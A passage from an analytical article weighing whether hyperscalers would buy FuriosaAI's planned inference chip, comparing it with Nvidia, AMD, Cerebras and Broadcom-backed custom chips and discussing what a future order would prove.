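Nvidia is also moving into specialised inference chips. Schilling reports in *Mit HBM4 anstatt GDDR7* that Rubin CPX, which Nvidia designed mainly for prefill, should arrive in early 2027 with HBM4. FuriosaAI's comparison with general-purpose GPUs will matter less if customers can buy separate Nvidia chips for the two phases of inference.

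### Would a hyperscaler buy it?

The best evidence of demand for outside suppliers is OpenAI's $20 billion multi-year deal with Cerebras, an American maker of very large AI chips. OpenAI bought this capacity while developing its own chip, Jalapeño, so a company with its own chip may still want someone else's. Reuters reported in November 2026 that Microsoft, which also has its own accelerators, had signed a cloud deal with Cerebras.

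Limited electricity gives hyperscalers another reason to consider alternatives to Nvidia if a rival's chip is more efficient. Cerebras' chief executive, Andrew Feldman, blamed delivery delays under the OpenAI deal on shortages of land and power, not on chip production.

But FuriosaAI may find it difficult to follow Cerebras's example. Cerebras books the OpenAI deal as cloud and services revenue, so OpenAI is buying computing capacity and not just chips. If hyperscalers wanted the same from FuriosaAI, it would have to finance data centres as well as chip production.

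The strongest reason to doubt the demand is that several likely buyers already work with Broadcom. Google, Meta and OpenAI can get Broadcom's packaging and network technology for their own designs without also paying FuriosaAI a margin. Meta's MTIA 500 will have 89% of the memory, 94% of the calculation speed and 58% of the bandwidth planned for FuriosaAI's chip. For Meta to buy from FuriosaAI as well, the extra bandwidth or FuriosaAI's software would have to justify supporting another kind of chip.

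Better specifications may not win over Nvidia's customers either. AMD's MI455X has 50% more memory and 21% more bandwidth than Rubin, but Hardwareluxx doubts in *Für Vera Rubin* that this will bring AMD a matching market share, because Nvidia has spent years building its software, networks and complete racks. One Nvidia customer told The Information that memory per GPU wasn't a top concern and that the long-term relationship mattered more. Paik concedes in TechRadar's *The AI data centers of 2036 won’t be filled with GPUs* that very few hardware startups have made inroads against Nvidia.

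FuriosaAI has more support at home. South Korea's National Growth Fund supplied $280 million of the $620 million FuriosaAI raised in October, and none of the investors the company names is a hyperscaler. Megazone Cloud, a Korean cloud company, wants to supply 300 billion won (about $230 million) worth of FuriosaAI chips within five years, according to ZDNet Korea. That is roughly 1% of the value of OpenAI's deal with Cerebras. Korean customers could probably keep FuriosaAI in business for a while, but it would need far larger orders to justify a system designed for hyperscalers.

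A binding order from a named hyperscaler would therefore be important evidence, especially if it came after tests of the samples. Such a buyer can compare the chip with Nvidia's, AMD's and its own on real work, and it knows each supplier's prices. An order for tens of thousands of chips would show that FuriosaAI's offer was competitive for at least some of that work, while an order for a few hundred would only be a trial. Even a large order wouldn't prove that the chip was the most efficient, since the buyer might mainly want faster delivery or a better bargaining position with Nvidia.

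An order placed before the samples arrive would be weaker evidence of the chip's performance, because the buyer would have to rely on simulations and RNGD's record. It could still help FuriosaAI a great deal if it included an advance payment that the company could use to reserve memory. The lack of an order so far is little evidence either way, because there is no chip to test. RNGD's first reported purchase order came about 18 months after its first samples, so even a successful chip might not have a large public order until late 2029.
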